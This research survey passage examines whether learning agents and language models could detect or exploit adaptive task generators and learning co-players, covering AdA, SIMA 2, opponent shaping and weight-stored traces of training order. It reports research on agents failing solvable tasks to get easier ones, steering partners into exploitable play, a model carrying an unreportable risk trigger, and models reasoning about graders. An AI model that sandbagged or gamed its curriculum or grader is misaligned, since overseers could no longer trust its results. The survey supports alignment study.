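Replay makes the memory requirement much larger, because AdA trains on each chosen task for 30 attempts. At 150 steps per attempt, each task takes 4,500 steps, so an agent that played all 30 attempts in a row would fill its 1,800-step memory before it was halfway through. A record of 56 such tasks would take 252,000 steps. To let AdA track its curriculum, DeepMind would have to change the task more often, extend the memory greatly or train AdA to keep compact summaries of past tasks.

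The generator would also have to respond in a way AdA could detect. With 1,000 tasks in the archive, a result on one task changes only that task's score. Suppose a bad last attempt doubled the task's chance of coming up at the next replay, from 0.001 to 0.002. The task would still take an average of 500 replays, or 2.25 million steps, to come up again. The filter is even harder to track, because it relies on test runs that never enter the record of a training block. A generator that chose its next task based on AdA's latest visible score would be far easier to detect, provided it treated each copy of AdA separately.

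Finally, DeepMind would have to train AdA to use the record, by giving it sequences of tasks with rewards that counted across task boundaries and depended on anticipating what came next. The comparison of longer memories suggests that this step is essential, since AdA used extra memory only once its training blocks were long enough to require it.

### Later systems

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the first of these changes in *Cross-Episodic Curriculum for Transformer Agents*. They used the same kind of network as AdA but kept its memory from one attempt to the next, even though each attempt had a new task configuration. They trained it to imitate recorded attempts, ordered so that the recorded agent became more skilled and, in some versions, the mazes became larger. Although this training stopped at easier levels, the network beat an agent that had worked up to the test difficulty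 by reinforcement learning on their hardest maze task. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they reported its best run of consecutive test attempts and the other agent's overall average.

This network could learn that mazes get harder as play improves, but not that one causes the other. Difficulty and skill both rise over the recorded sequence, as they would if the learner improved while the mazes got harder on a preset schedule. The network's inputs also leave out rewards, so it would have to infer its results from its observations.

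Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, used a more responsive generator but kept AdA's kind of memory. The paper trained an in-context learner on a simplified, grid-based relative of XLand. A second agent explores each environment first and earns reward for reaching states that the learner would find hard to reach. A network predicts how often the learner would fail to reach each of these states in its last few attempts, after it has had time to adapt, and the generator picks a goal of intermediate difficulty. The learner isn't told the goal and must infer it from its rewards. Its memory covers several attempts at one goal in one environment, so it has no more evidence than AdA about how its results affect later goals.

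Researchers have also looked for better ways to use a long record. Hoppmann and Scholz describe newer networks with separate attention layers for comparing whole attempts. *METTA* (2026) includes one of these networks among its baselines and tests whether agents benefit from long context in a maze with reward only at the goal. Such methods could help an agent use a record of many tasks, but only if the training program lets the agent keep one.

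Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 comes much closer to meeting the requirements. It is a version of the Gemini language model that plays video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a training method in which a second Gemini model sets the agent's tasks. This second model can change the task as the agent plays and follow the agent's performance within an attempt to find tasks it is likely to learn from, so it can respond much faster than AdA's generators. World models could let a generator change the surroundings just as quickly. Google's Genie 4, released as a research preview in October 2026, lets users alter a simulated world by typing while it runs, and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

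SIMA 2's memory includes earlier instructions, recent images and its own reasoning, so it can hold two tasks in sequence along with what the agent did on the first. The agent's inputs don't include the scores that a third Gemini model gives its attempts, but the agent can often see on the screen whether it succeeded. The scores go into a bank of experience for training the next generation of the agent (Google DeepMind, 2025).

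One remaining obstacle is the agent's memory, which the SIMA team describes as relatively short because the agent has to react quickly. Another is that the team cut most of the human gameplay used for training into pieces with a single instruction each, which gives the agent little incentive to learn how one instruction leads to another. A smaller set of examples includes chains of instructions. In a separate setup, a larger Gemini model directs SIMA 2 and passes itself a written summary each time it runs, which could preserve a record of tasks beyond the context window.

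Some of SIMA 2's tests already depend in a simple way on the agent's results. The agent gets a series of instructions in a fixed order, and each one arrives only after it completes the previous one. An agent that remembered even two or three of these instructions would have direct evidence that finishing a task triggers the next.

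## Experiments in which an agent must track a partner that learns

The Adaptive Agent never had both a result and the task that followed it in memory at the same time, so its training can't show whether a learner that remembered both would use them. A direct test would give a learner this memory and an adaptive curriculum, then check whether it used its results to predict its tasks. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one may exist outside the machine-learning preprints where most of this work appears. The closest experiments replace the task generator with a co-player that learns.

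In these experiments, two agents play a simple game many times. Each game is one attempt, usually with many steps, and a series of games against the same co-player is a match, which corresponds to a task block. The co-player updates its policy after each game, so the agent's actions in one game affect how the co-player plays the next. The agent can exploit this by leading the co-player into habits that benefit the agent, which researchers call opponent shaping.

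### How a learning co-player differs from a task generator

Like an adaptive generator, a learning co-player responds to the agent's earlier behaviour after a delay, so the agent's memory has to span the co-player's update. But a co-player provides far more evidence because it moves at every step. A game of 100 steps gives the agent 100 samples of the co-player's current policy, whereas a generator makes one choice per task. The co-player's moves also directly affect the agent's reward, so predicting them is immediately useful. A generator affects reward only through the tasks it sends, so predicting its choices may not help the learner. An agent that fails to track a co-player would probably also fail with a generator, but success with a co-player is weaker evidence that it could do so with a generator.

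Following a partner's changes is also easier than detecting that the partner responds to the agent. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) includes a simulated landing task in which the partner's position alternates from one interaction to the next. The paper's method, LILI, predicts the partner's next strategy and learned the task about as fast as an agent that was told the strategy. Three other methods landed successfully only about half the time. But an agent could predict this alternation without considering its own behaviour. *RILI* (2022) describes LILI as assuming that the partner always changes in the same way. RILI instead encodes a history of interactions to deal with partners that change in different ways.

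### Shaper and the value of memory across games

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained a recurrent agent called Shaper. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, a match consisted of 100 games of 100 steps. The co-player was an ordinary reinforcement learner that started each match untrained. Shaper kept its recurrent state until the end of the match, so its memory spanned all 10,000 steps of the co-player's learning. Training updated Shaper's weights only between matches, with the aim of raising its total reward over a match. In the tests, its weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt to a new co-player only through its recurrent state.

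Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with two earlier methods. The first, M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), uses two networks. An inner network plays and starts each game with an empty memory, while an outer network works across games and adjusts how the inner one plays. The second method, from *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), trains a single network without memory, which in these games sees only the last pair of moves.

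In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player −3. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and the agent wins a point from the co-player if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The table shows average scores per step, with the agent's score first.

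| Agent | Memory | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | Kept for the whole match | −0.1 / −2.8 | 0.9 / −0.9 |
| M-FOS | One network cleared each game, one not | −0.6 / −2.3 | 0.8 / −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | Last pair of moves only | −1.0 / −1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Second ordinary learner | Last pair of moves only | −2.0 / −2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Memory mattered most in matching pennies. The Good Shepherd network's policy stayed the same throughout the match, so the co-player could always hold it to an average of zero by choosing at random. Shaper's score of 0.9 means it matched the co-player's choice about 95 per cent of the time. According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS exploits an ordinary learner in this game by continually leading it from one exploitable policy to another and staying ahead of its changes. This requires up-to-date information about the co-player's policy.

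### When the co-player stops learning

One of Khan and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring whether an agent can tell an adaptive partner from one that doesn't adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player learned normally for two games and then stopped updating. From then on, the agent could no longer influence the co-player's learning and did best by exploiting its final policy. Shaper changed its behaviour after the stop, defecting both against co-players that had ended up defecting and against those that had ended up cooperating, which could no longer learn to retaliate. Its average reward was −0.8 per step, compared with −1.25 for the comparison agent, which kept playing as if the co-player were still learning.

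It isn't clear which agent scored −1.25. The paper's table lists it as Shaper without "context", meaning information from earlier games in the match, which would be a version of Shaper with its memory cleared between games. But the description of the experiment and the graphs compare Shaper with the Good Shepherd network, which remembers neither earlier games nor earlier moves in the same game. If the score belongs to that network, the gap of 0.45 reflects both kinds of memory, so the test doesn't show how much memory across games contributed.

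Even with the right comparison agent, the test would measure reward rather than knowledge. Shaper's scores can't show whether it recognised that the co-player had stopped learning, or just responded to what the co-player was doing in a way that happened to work for both learning and frozen partners.

### Why clearing memory mattered only in short games

A second test, in matching pennies, isolates memory across games more clearly. Khan and colleagues cleared Shaper's recurrent state after every game, so that it could remember only the current one. With games of two steps, normal Shaper scored 0.5 and the cleared version scored 0.0. With games of 100 steps, both scored 0.5. The paper calls the cleared version "without history" in its table and "without context" in its text. "Without context" is correct by the paper's definitions, because history means the record of the current game, which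 this version still had.

The co-player's policy changes only between games, so an agent can learn it from scratch in each game if the game is long enough. Suppose that in one game the co-player plays one side of the coin 80 per cent of the time. An agent that knows which side this is can play it every time and earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step on average. An agent with an empty memory has to find out first, but in a 100-step game it could spend ten steps doing so and still average 0.6 per step over the other 90.

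In a two-step game, the uninformed agent has to guess on the first step and has seen only one of the co-player's moves before the second. If it copies that move, the choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, for an expected 0.36 points on that step. It therefore averages 0.18 points over the two steps, less than a third of what the informed agent earns. A co-player that learns to switch sides after its first move can eliminate even this gain.

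The number of the partner's choices that fit into the agent's memory span is therefore what matters. A learner that loses its memory after each task sees only one choice by its generator, even if the task lasts thousands of steps. This is less evidence than the cleared agent had in the two-step games. But a learner with a memory span of a hundred tasks might identify a simple rule from scratch in each span, and would gain little from remembering further back.

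### Averaging memory across parallel games

The co-player learned from a batch of games that ran in parallel, while each of Shaper's recurrent states recorded only one of them. A state could therefore lack information about most of the experience behind the co-player's next update. Khan and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing each state *h* with the average over the batch at every step:

*h* ← λ × (average of all states) + (1 − λ) × *h*,

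where λ sets how much of the average to mix in. This made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to M-FOS in matching pennies or to Shaper in either game. They suggest that the parallel games were too similar for the average to add much.

The same technique could matter more when the generator responds to the average result of many copies. Mixing the copies' states could then undo part of the dilution, much as a shared log would.

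### Doing well without tracking the partner

High scores against learning partners don't always require memory. Balaguer and colleagues trained a network, which they call a mechanism, to increase its total reward while a simulated partner learned against it for 50 steps. They then fixed its policy. In the prisoner's dilemma it clearly outperformed standard strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. In the other 11 two-player games they tried, it only equalled the best alternative. The mechanism's weights reflect how partners tend to learn, but it keeps no record that would show whether its current partner is learning.

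Memory can also be unnecessary when the current state shows enough about the past. In CoinGame, two players move around a small grid and earn a point for each coin they pick up. Each coin belongs to one player, who loses two points if the other takes it. The memoryless Good Shepherd network averaged 5.44 points per game, against 4.63 for Shaper. Khan and colleagues found that the positions of players and coins often reveal earlier moves. For example, a new coin appears as soon as a player takes one, so if both players are on the same square as a coin, they have almost certainly just gone for the same coin.

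They also found that a skilled agent could win CoinGame by taking nearly all the coins, which left the co-player with too few rewards to learn from. They changed the co-player's view of the grid so that it could learn even against a skilled opponent. Without a safeguard like this, an agent may score highly only because it has stopped its co-player from learning.

In a larger grid game based on the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins that determine how they play when they meet. Two ordinary learners earned 5.6 points each per game. Shaper earned 22.4 and its co-player 21.5. The memoryless network earned 16.2 and M-FOS earned 15.5. Shaper succeeded partly by collecting most of the coins early in the match, especially the defect coins, so that the co-player learned mainly from cooperating.

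The original M-FOS experiments show another way to manage without memory. In the two-move games, Lu and colleagues gave the outer network the complete policies of both players from the previous game. The network had no memory and needed none, because the co-player's next update depended only on these policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 while the co-player averaged −2.14, which is worse than the co-player would have done by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the co-player was cooperative, then switched repeatedly between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep it going. The equivalent for a task generator would be to show the learner the generator's current settings, such as its replay scores. A memoryless learner could then respond to the generator's state without having seen how it came about.

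### Evidence from people

Balaguer and colleagues also tested a mechanism with human players. In groups of four, people decided how much of their money to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the mechanism divided it among them. Over ten rounds, groups did better with the trained mechanism than with standard rules such as equal shares. Of the responses from the 236 groups, 39 per cent came from random replacements for people who had dropped out, and the analysis excluded these. The experiment shows that people adapted to the mechanism, but because each mechanism followed a fixed rule, it did not test whether they would notice one that was also adapting.

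The infant experiment that Butko and Movellan modelled is closer to the question. Infants made more sounds with the responsive robot than with a yoked control that played recorded answers, so they were sensitive to whether the robot responded to them and not just to the sounds it made. But the robot answered within seconds, while a learner may wait a whole task for its generator to respond.

### What training has to reward

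Memory across games is useful only if training gives the agent a reason to use it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out how to credit an action that influences a partner's learning. Suppose the co-player updates its policy from *B* parallel games. The credit for an action in one of them is then

(1/*B*) × (the agent's remaining reward in that game) + (its reward in all later games, averaged over the *B* parallel series).

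With 100 parallel games, a single action has only a small effect on the co-player's update, but that update affects all 100 next games. A training rule that includes only later games in the same series omits the effect on the other 99.

Agents trained with the correct rule learned to exploit ordinary learners and to cooperate with one another, without being told which kind of partner they had. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with a rule that ignored the parallel games, the whole group ended up defecting. The agents also failed to cooperate with one another when the training pool contained no ordinary learners. The researchers' explanation is that the agents could then no longer observe a partner learning during a match.

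Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that an agent can learn to adapt to its partner without seeing the partner update its weights. They trained recurrent agents on prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Many of these strategies respond to what the agent just did, much as the 0.7/0.3 generator responds to the learner's last result. The agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, so it had to work out the opponent's strategy from the moves.

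To see whether agents did this, Weis and colleagues trained some only against the random strategies and tested them on specific ones. Within a single game, the agents moved towards the best response to each opponent. This adaptation also made them exploitable. A new agent trained against a copy of one with fixed weights learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

When trained against the full mixture of opponents, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. They defected instead when they received a description of each fixed opponent's strategy, or a signal that the opponent was another learner, and so no longer had to infer it. They also defected when they trained only against another learning agent. For one of the two training algorithms, this second change also replaced the data for an initial round of training, so the missing opponents may not be the only cause.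 Both comparisons measure cooperation, which is only indirect evidence of how well the agents tracked their opponents. Their adaptation to specific strategies is more direct evidence.

A simplified version of this game shows when tracking pays. In Weis and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Suppose half the partners are responsive and cooperate with probability 0.9 after the agent cooperates and 0.1 after it defects. The other half toss a fair coin. The agent's average reward per round is then:

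| Agent's policy | Responsive partner | Coin-tossing partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Best policy for each partner | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

By the earlier calculation for a 0.9/0.1 generator, an ideal observer who cooperates at random half the time needs about 13 rounds to tell the partners apart with odds of 100 to 1, and earns 0.5 per round in those rounds. If it then plays the best policy, it averages about 0.85 per round over a 100-round game, compared with 0.6 from always defecting. In a game of fewer than about 17 rounds, the same plan would earn less than always defecting.

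If the responsive partners used probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, always cooperating with them would earn 0.4 and always defecting would earn 0.6. Defecting would then be best with every partner, so training would not reward the agent for detecting the response. Detection would take about 56 rounds, so a 100-round game would still be long enough for it.

Training would likewise teach a learner to track its generator only if the learner met generators that respond in different ways and its best action depended on which one it had. Its reward would also have to cover enough later tasks to include the benefit of tracking. A learner that trains with a single generator and earns reward separately for each task meets neither condition. Telling the learner which generator it has would remove the need to infer it, as the opponent descriptions did for Weis and colleagues' agents.

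Language models can also learn to shape a partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model from Google's Gemma family in matches of five 20-round games. Its prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome since the match began, such as how often both players had cooperated. The co-player, a copy of the same base model, updated its weights after each game. The trained model led its co-player into outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and encouraged coordination in cooperative ones.

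A few counts were therefore enough for successful shaping. But the counts lose the order of events, and their total indicates roughly how far the match has progressed, so the model could have learned a fixed schedule that works on typical co-players. The main comparison was with a model that had no counts and was trained to maximise its reward in each game separately. Because the two models differed in both the counts and the training objective, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

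### When a learner's answers change its next problem

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) came closer to a test with a task generator. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Each problem depends on the learner's previous answer, so the source of the problems is an adaptive generator. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by σ² at the next step, where σ² is the usual variance of the first number. This reduces the total expected error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

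Ordinary training, which adjusted the learner to reduce its current error, didn't produce learners that made their own later problems easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured learners whose parameters made their later problems easier, and many runs ended with learners that did so. The learner couldn't have detected the pattern from a record, because it had no inputs and no working memory.

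In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gave more reward immediately, while cooperating improved the next reward. Krueger and colleagues used a training objective that counted only immediate reward, but agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still sometimes learned to cooperate. A designer therefore can't assume that a learner will ignore its effect on later tasks just because its objective leaves out later rewards.

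They also tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each one's actions affect the problems another learner gets. It removed the effect in both tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where the learners' choices changed users' interests.

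## What training leaves in the weights when working memory is cleared

The prediction learner in Krueger and colleagues' tests had no inputs and no working memory, yet selection still left it with parameters that made its later problems easier. A generator's responses can therefore affect a learner even when its working memory is cleared between tasks. Each training update changes the weights according to recent results, and the weights carry that change into every later task, acting as a slow memory that clearing working memory doesn't erase.

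An adaptive curriculum can shape what the learner assumes about its tasks. Training can also favour behaviour that benefits from the generator's responses, such as failing a solvable task to get easier ones later. The network can also learn to represent that its tasks depend on its results, in a form it can use to predict tasks or answer questions. This is more demanding, and neither skewed assumptions nor exploitative behaviour requires it.

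Weights are a poor record of any single result. Suppose a learner fails a task, a training update follows, and the next task is easier. The weights now differ slightly from what they would have been after a success, so they still carry a trace of the failure. To use that trace, the network would have to turn the small difference into a prediction. Ordinary training does not teach it to do this, because each update is calculated to improve results on the current attempts, without accounting for its effect on later tasks. Many training programs also average several attempts into each update, which makes individual results harder to recover.

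### Skewed assumptions about hidden facts

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) examines how a curriculum can distort a learner's assumptions through curriculum-induced covariate shift, a mismatch between the mix of tasks in the curriculum and the mix the learner will meet in use. The mismatch changes the best policy only if it involves something the learner can't work out from its observations. For example, training a driver on too many icy roads does no harm if the driver can see the ice and the training also includes clear roads. A driver who can't see the ice has to rely on how common it was in training.

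In one test, the learner crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without being able to tell which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. In the true mix of tasks, the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time, so always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. If a curriculum raises the apple's share to 80 per cent, the averages become 2.4 and 2, and the learner does better in training by eating apples. Back in the true mix, that habit earns 0.9 less per task than eating bananas would. Apples become the better choice when their share passes 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

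A generator that selects high-regret tasks tends to push the share of apple tasks back and forth across this line. A learner that always eats bananas has a regret of 3 on apple tasks and none on banana tasks, so the generator sends more apple tasks. Once the learner switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana tasks, so the generator sends more banana tasks. When Jiang and colleagues used robust replay, the share of apple tasks swung widely, and the learner did worse than one trained on random tasks.

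The learner's preference for a fruit thus partly reflects which tasks the generator recently sent, but not why it sent them. A fixed list with 80 per cent apple tasks would produce the same preference.

### Correcting the assumptions

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum set the number of rooms but always draw the correct fruit from the true mix. This worked well in the fruit test. It is less useful when the learner needs extra practice with a rare condition, because the curriculum can no longer make that condition more frequent.

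Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose everything but changes what the learner trains on. At each step of a replayed task, it does the following:

1. It copies the current state into a second simulator.
2. It redraws the hidden facts from their true distribution, given what the learner has observed so far.
3. It applies the learner's action in the second simulator and trains the learner on the resulting reward and next state.

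The experiments tested this on race tracks with invisible ice. In the true distribution, one tile in 16 is icy on average, but the rate varies from track to track. If a car has crossed ten tiles and four were icy, the estimated rate for the rest of that track rises to 5/26, or 19 per cent. SAMPLR redraws the tiles ahead at rates consistent with this evidence, regardless of how icy the curriculum's chosen track is.

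The table shows average scores on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tasks | Replay | Replay with ice drawn from the true distribution | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched the simpler correction under normal conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Uncorrected replay did worst throughout. It included less ice than random sampling did, probably because clear tracks allow higher scores and therefore higher regret. This is the opposite of Jiang and colleagues' introductory example, in which a curriculum includes too much ice and makes the driver too cautious. It can be hard to predict which way a curriculum will skew a learner's assumptions.

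SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to any state and a designer who knows the true distribution of the hidden facts. If training fully succeeds, the learner makes the best choices for that distribution whatever the curriculum favoured, so its caution on the road no longer reveals how much ice the generator included. Other traces could remain, such as greater skill at the kinds of corner it practised most.

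### How selection favours influence over later tasks

Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test shows how a learner can come to exploit an adaptive source without any record of it. The agent plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5.

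Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if reward follows it, and set them to count only the immediate reward. The benefit of cooperating came one step later, so the algorithm credited it to the next move and the agents learned to defect. Similarly, the number-predicting learner made no use of its influence because training adjusted each prediction to reduce the current error and did not account for the benefit to the next problem.

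The copying step in population-based training acts as an outer loop around this training. It can favour cooperation even though it scores each learner only on its latest reward. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 at every later step. A learner that defects now has probably been defecting for a while, so its latest reward is probably −0.5, while a steady cooperator's is 0. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent copying, and it appeared even with copying after every step.

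An outer loop can also favour cooperation by optimising reward over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

Q-learning produced cooperation without an outer loop. The agent kept a running average of the reward from each move and usually chose the move with the higher average. Because it tended to repeat itself, most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and most of its defections followed defection. The averages therefore mixed the effects of the current and previous moves. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and this pattern persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just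 cooperated; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

The agent remembered its rewards only as two averages. These were enough for it to benefit from its influence on later rewards, but they didn't contain the rule linking one move to the next reward.

Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best are running an outer loop. If they judge each version by its score on tasks from its own adaptive generator, they may favour one that has made its tasks easier. A fixed set of test problems would remove that advantage.

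### The limits of context swapping

With context swapping, learner *i* acts in environment copy (*i* + *t*) mod *N* at step *t*, where *N* is the number of learners and also the number of copies. A learner that cooperates therefore raises a rival's next reward, which is why swapping removed most of the cooperation. But with only ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

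The method depends on the learners being rivals, but many training programs run copies that share one set of weights. If a developer rotated only those copies, a benefit that one copy passed to another would still go to the same weights, and an outer loop comparing different sets of weights could still reward it.

In the simulated news recommender, where swapping didn't work well, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also made them change their readers more. Only recommenders with accuracy above about 60 per cent caused this extra change, while less accurate ones changed readers less than recommenders trained without population-based training. A weak learner that shows no sign of influencing its later tasks is therefore little evidence that a stronger one trained the same way won't influence its own.

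### Inference across separate training examples

Language models can learn facts that no single training example contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. Its experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In one, GPT-3.5 trained on thousands of separate statements about the distance from a code-named city to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the code name stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt, the model gave the right name 56 per cent of the time.

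A test with biased coins is closer to the problem of detecting a generator's response. Models were trained on the results of individual coin flips, then asked whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, more than the 56 tasks needed to identify the 0.7/0.3 generator. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to the two options reflected the training. The researchers could use these probabilities to correctly identify the coin's bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

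GPT-3.5 did worse when it had up to 200 of the examples in its context window instead of training on them. This shows that a model may have been able to learn something only through its weights, which clearing the context doesn't change. The comparison doesn't show that weights are the better memory in general, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate learning through weights and didn't let the model reason step by step about the examples in its window.

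In the coin test, every flip is direct evidence about the coin. An adaptive curriculum differs when the learner trains on one task at a time. Each example contains a task and perhaps its result, but the evidence that the generator responds to the learner is in which task followed which result. Shuffling the examples would destroy this evidence while leaving each example unchanged. Only the overall mix of tasks would remain, and a fixed list could reproduce that. If the prompt for each task also stated the previous result, every example would contain both a result and the task that followed it, and the learner's problem would be much more like the coin test.

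This kind of inference may also not be very general. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many cases fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector to the model's internal values, which steered it towards a concept it already had. A model trained on human writing has probably learned the concept of a test that adapts to the person taking it, but a model trained only on mathematics may not have.

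They also trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared and to act safely otherwise. It learned to do this almost perfectly but couldn't reliably report that it had a trigger. "Harder after a success, easier after a failure" is also a conditional rule, so a model might adapt to it without being able to describe it.

A correct description also wouldn't prove that the model had found the rule. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and found that the same mechanism links concepts whether or not one causes the other. It can therefore produce both true and false conclusions. A model that says its tasks adapt to it may have picked up the association from unrelated text.

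### Traces of training order

A model's weights retain some information about the order of its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. It could tell whether people left out of its own training came from the first set or the last with about 90 per cent accuracy. Neighbouring sets were harder to separate. After the model was trained further on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

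The model could also learn to report this information. In a version with two sets, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it to say which set a name came from, and it was right about 80 per cent of the time for names left out of that extra training. They don't claim that models use the information without such training.

The record that training leaves in the weights is too coarse to track most generators. Each of the six sets covered more than 2,500 people, with four questions about each person. In another test, every person appeared in two stages, with different questions in each, and the classifier had to identify which stage a given question came from. Its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

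In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten updates on each article, and repeated the cycle five times. No two articles appeared in the same context. Normally a model gets steadily worse at an article as it trains on others. Here, the model's error on the first article peaked around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. This recovery didn't happen when they shuffled the order in each cycle. It was generally stronger in larger models.

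The weights had stored some information about which articles were neighbours, but probably not about which came first. Training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it, which suggests that the network had learned to represent neighbours similarly. A learner tracking an adaptive generator needs the order, because it has to learn which task follows which result. The effect Yang and colleagues found also depended on repetition, and adaptive generators rarely repeat a whole sequence.

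None of these experiments used a generator that responded to the learner. Together they make it plausible that weights could store part of an adaptive sequence, but they don't show a model inferring from separate updates that its results determine its tasks.

### Language models trained by an adaptive proposer

Language models that train on problems from an adaptive proposer usually receive each problem in a separate context. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes answering a question as a one-step reinforcement learning problem, in which the model receives a question, writes an answer and gets a reward. The objective is the average reward per question, with no term for how an answer affects later questions. The training therefore resembles how Krueger and colleagues trained their agents before adding an outer loop.

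Such a model could still learn assumptions from how its problems are selected. The Player in CPMobius, for example, gets only problems of medium difficulty. It might learn that problems are almost never trivial or hopeless, and so treat quick answers as likely wrong and keep trying after a failed approach. These habits could waste effort outside training, where the mix of problems differs. This would be a case of curriculum-induced covariate shift, with the problem's difficulty as the hidden fact.

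The separation is weaker when one network both proposes and solves problems. If the proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, training directly rewards the network for predicting which problems it can solve about half the time. That information is stored in the same weights the network uses to solve problems, but the network may not use it when solving.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to reason about the process around their tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that over parts of reinforcement learning, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were rewarded, graded or overseen. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. In a separate post on reward-seeking, OpenAI reports that training checkpoints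 of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

Weights can therefore carry a habit of reasoning about graders from one context to the next. A model could correctly infer that something is scoring its current answer without inferring whether the score affects which problem the task generator gives it next. But grading and task selection are related closely enough that a model in the habit of reasoning about its grader might also reason about why it received a particular task.

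### Agents that keep notes between tasks

Notes are a more direct way to carry a result to the next task, because they can record it in words. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a library of written skills that persists across tasks. After enough failures, a language model reads the failed runs and writes new instructions, such as to check a file path before reading the file. The agent retrieves the most relevant instructions for each new task. Separately, when the user is away, a slower process updates the agent's weights by reinforcement learning. With both methods, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the paper's benchmark rose from 21.4 to 40.6 per cent.

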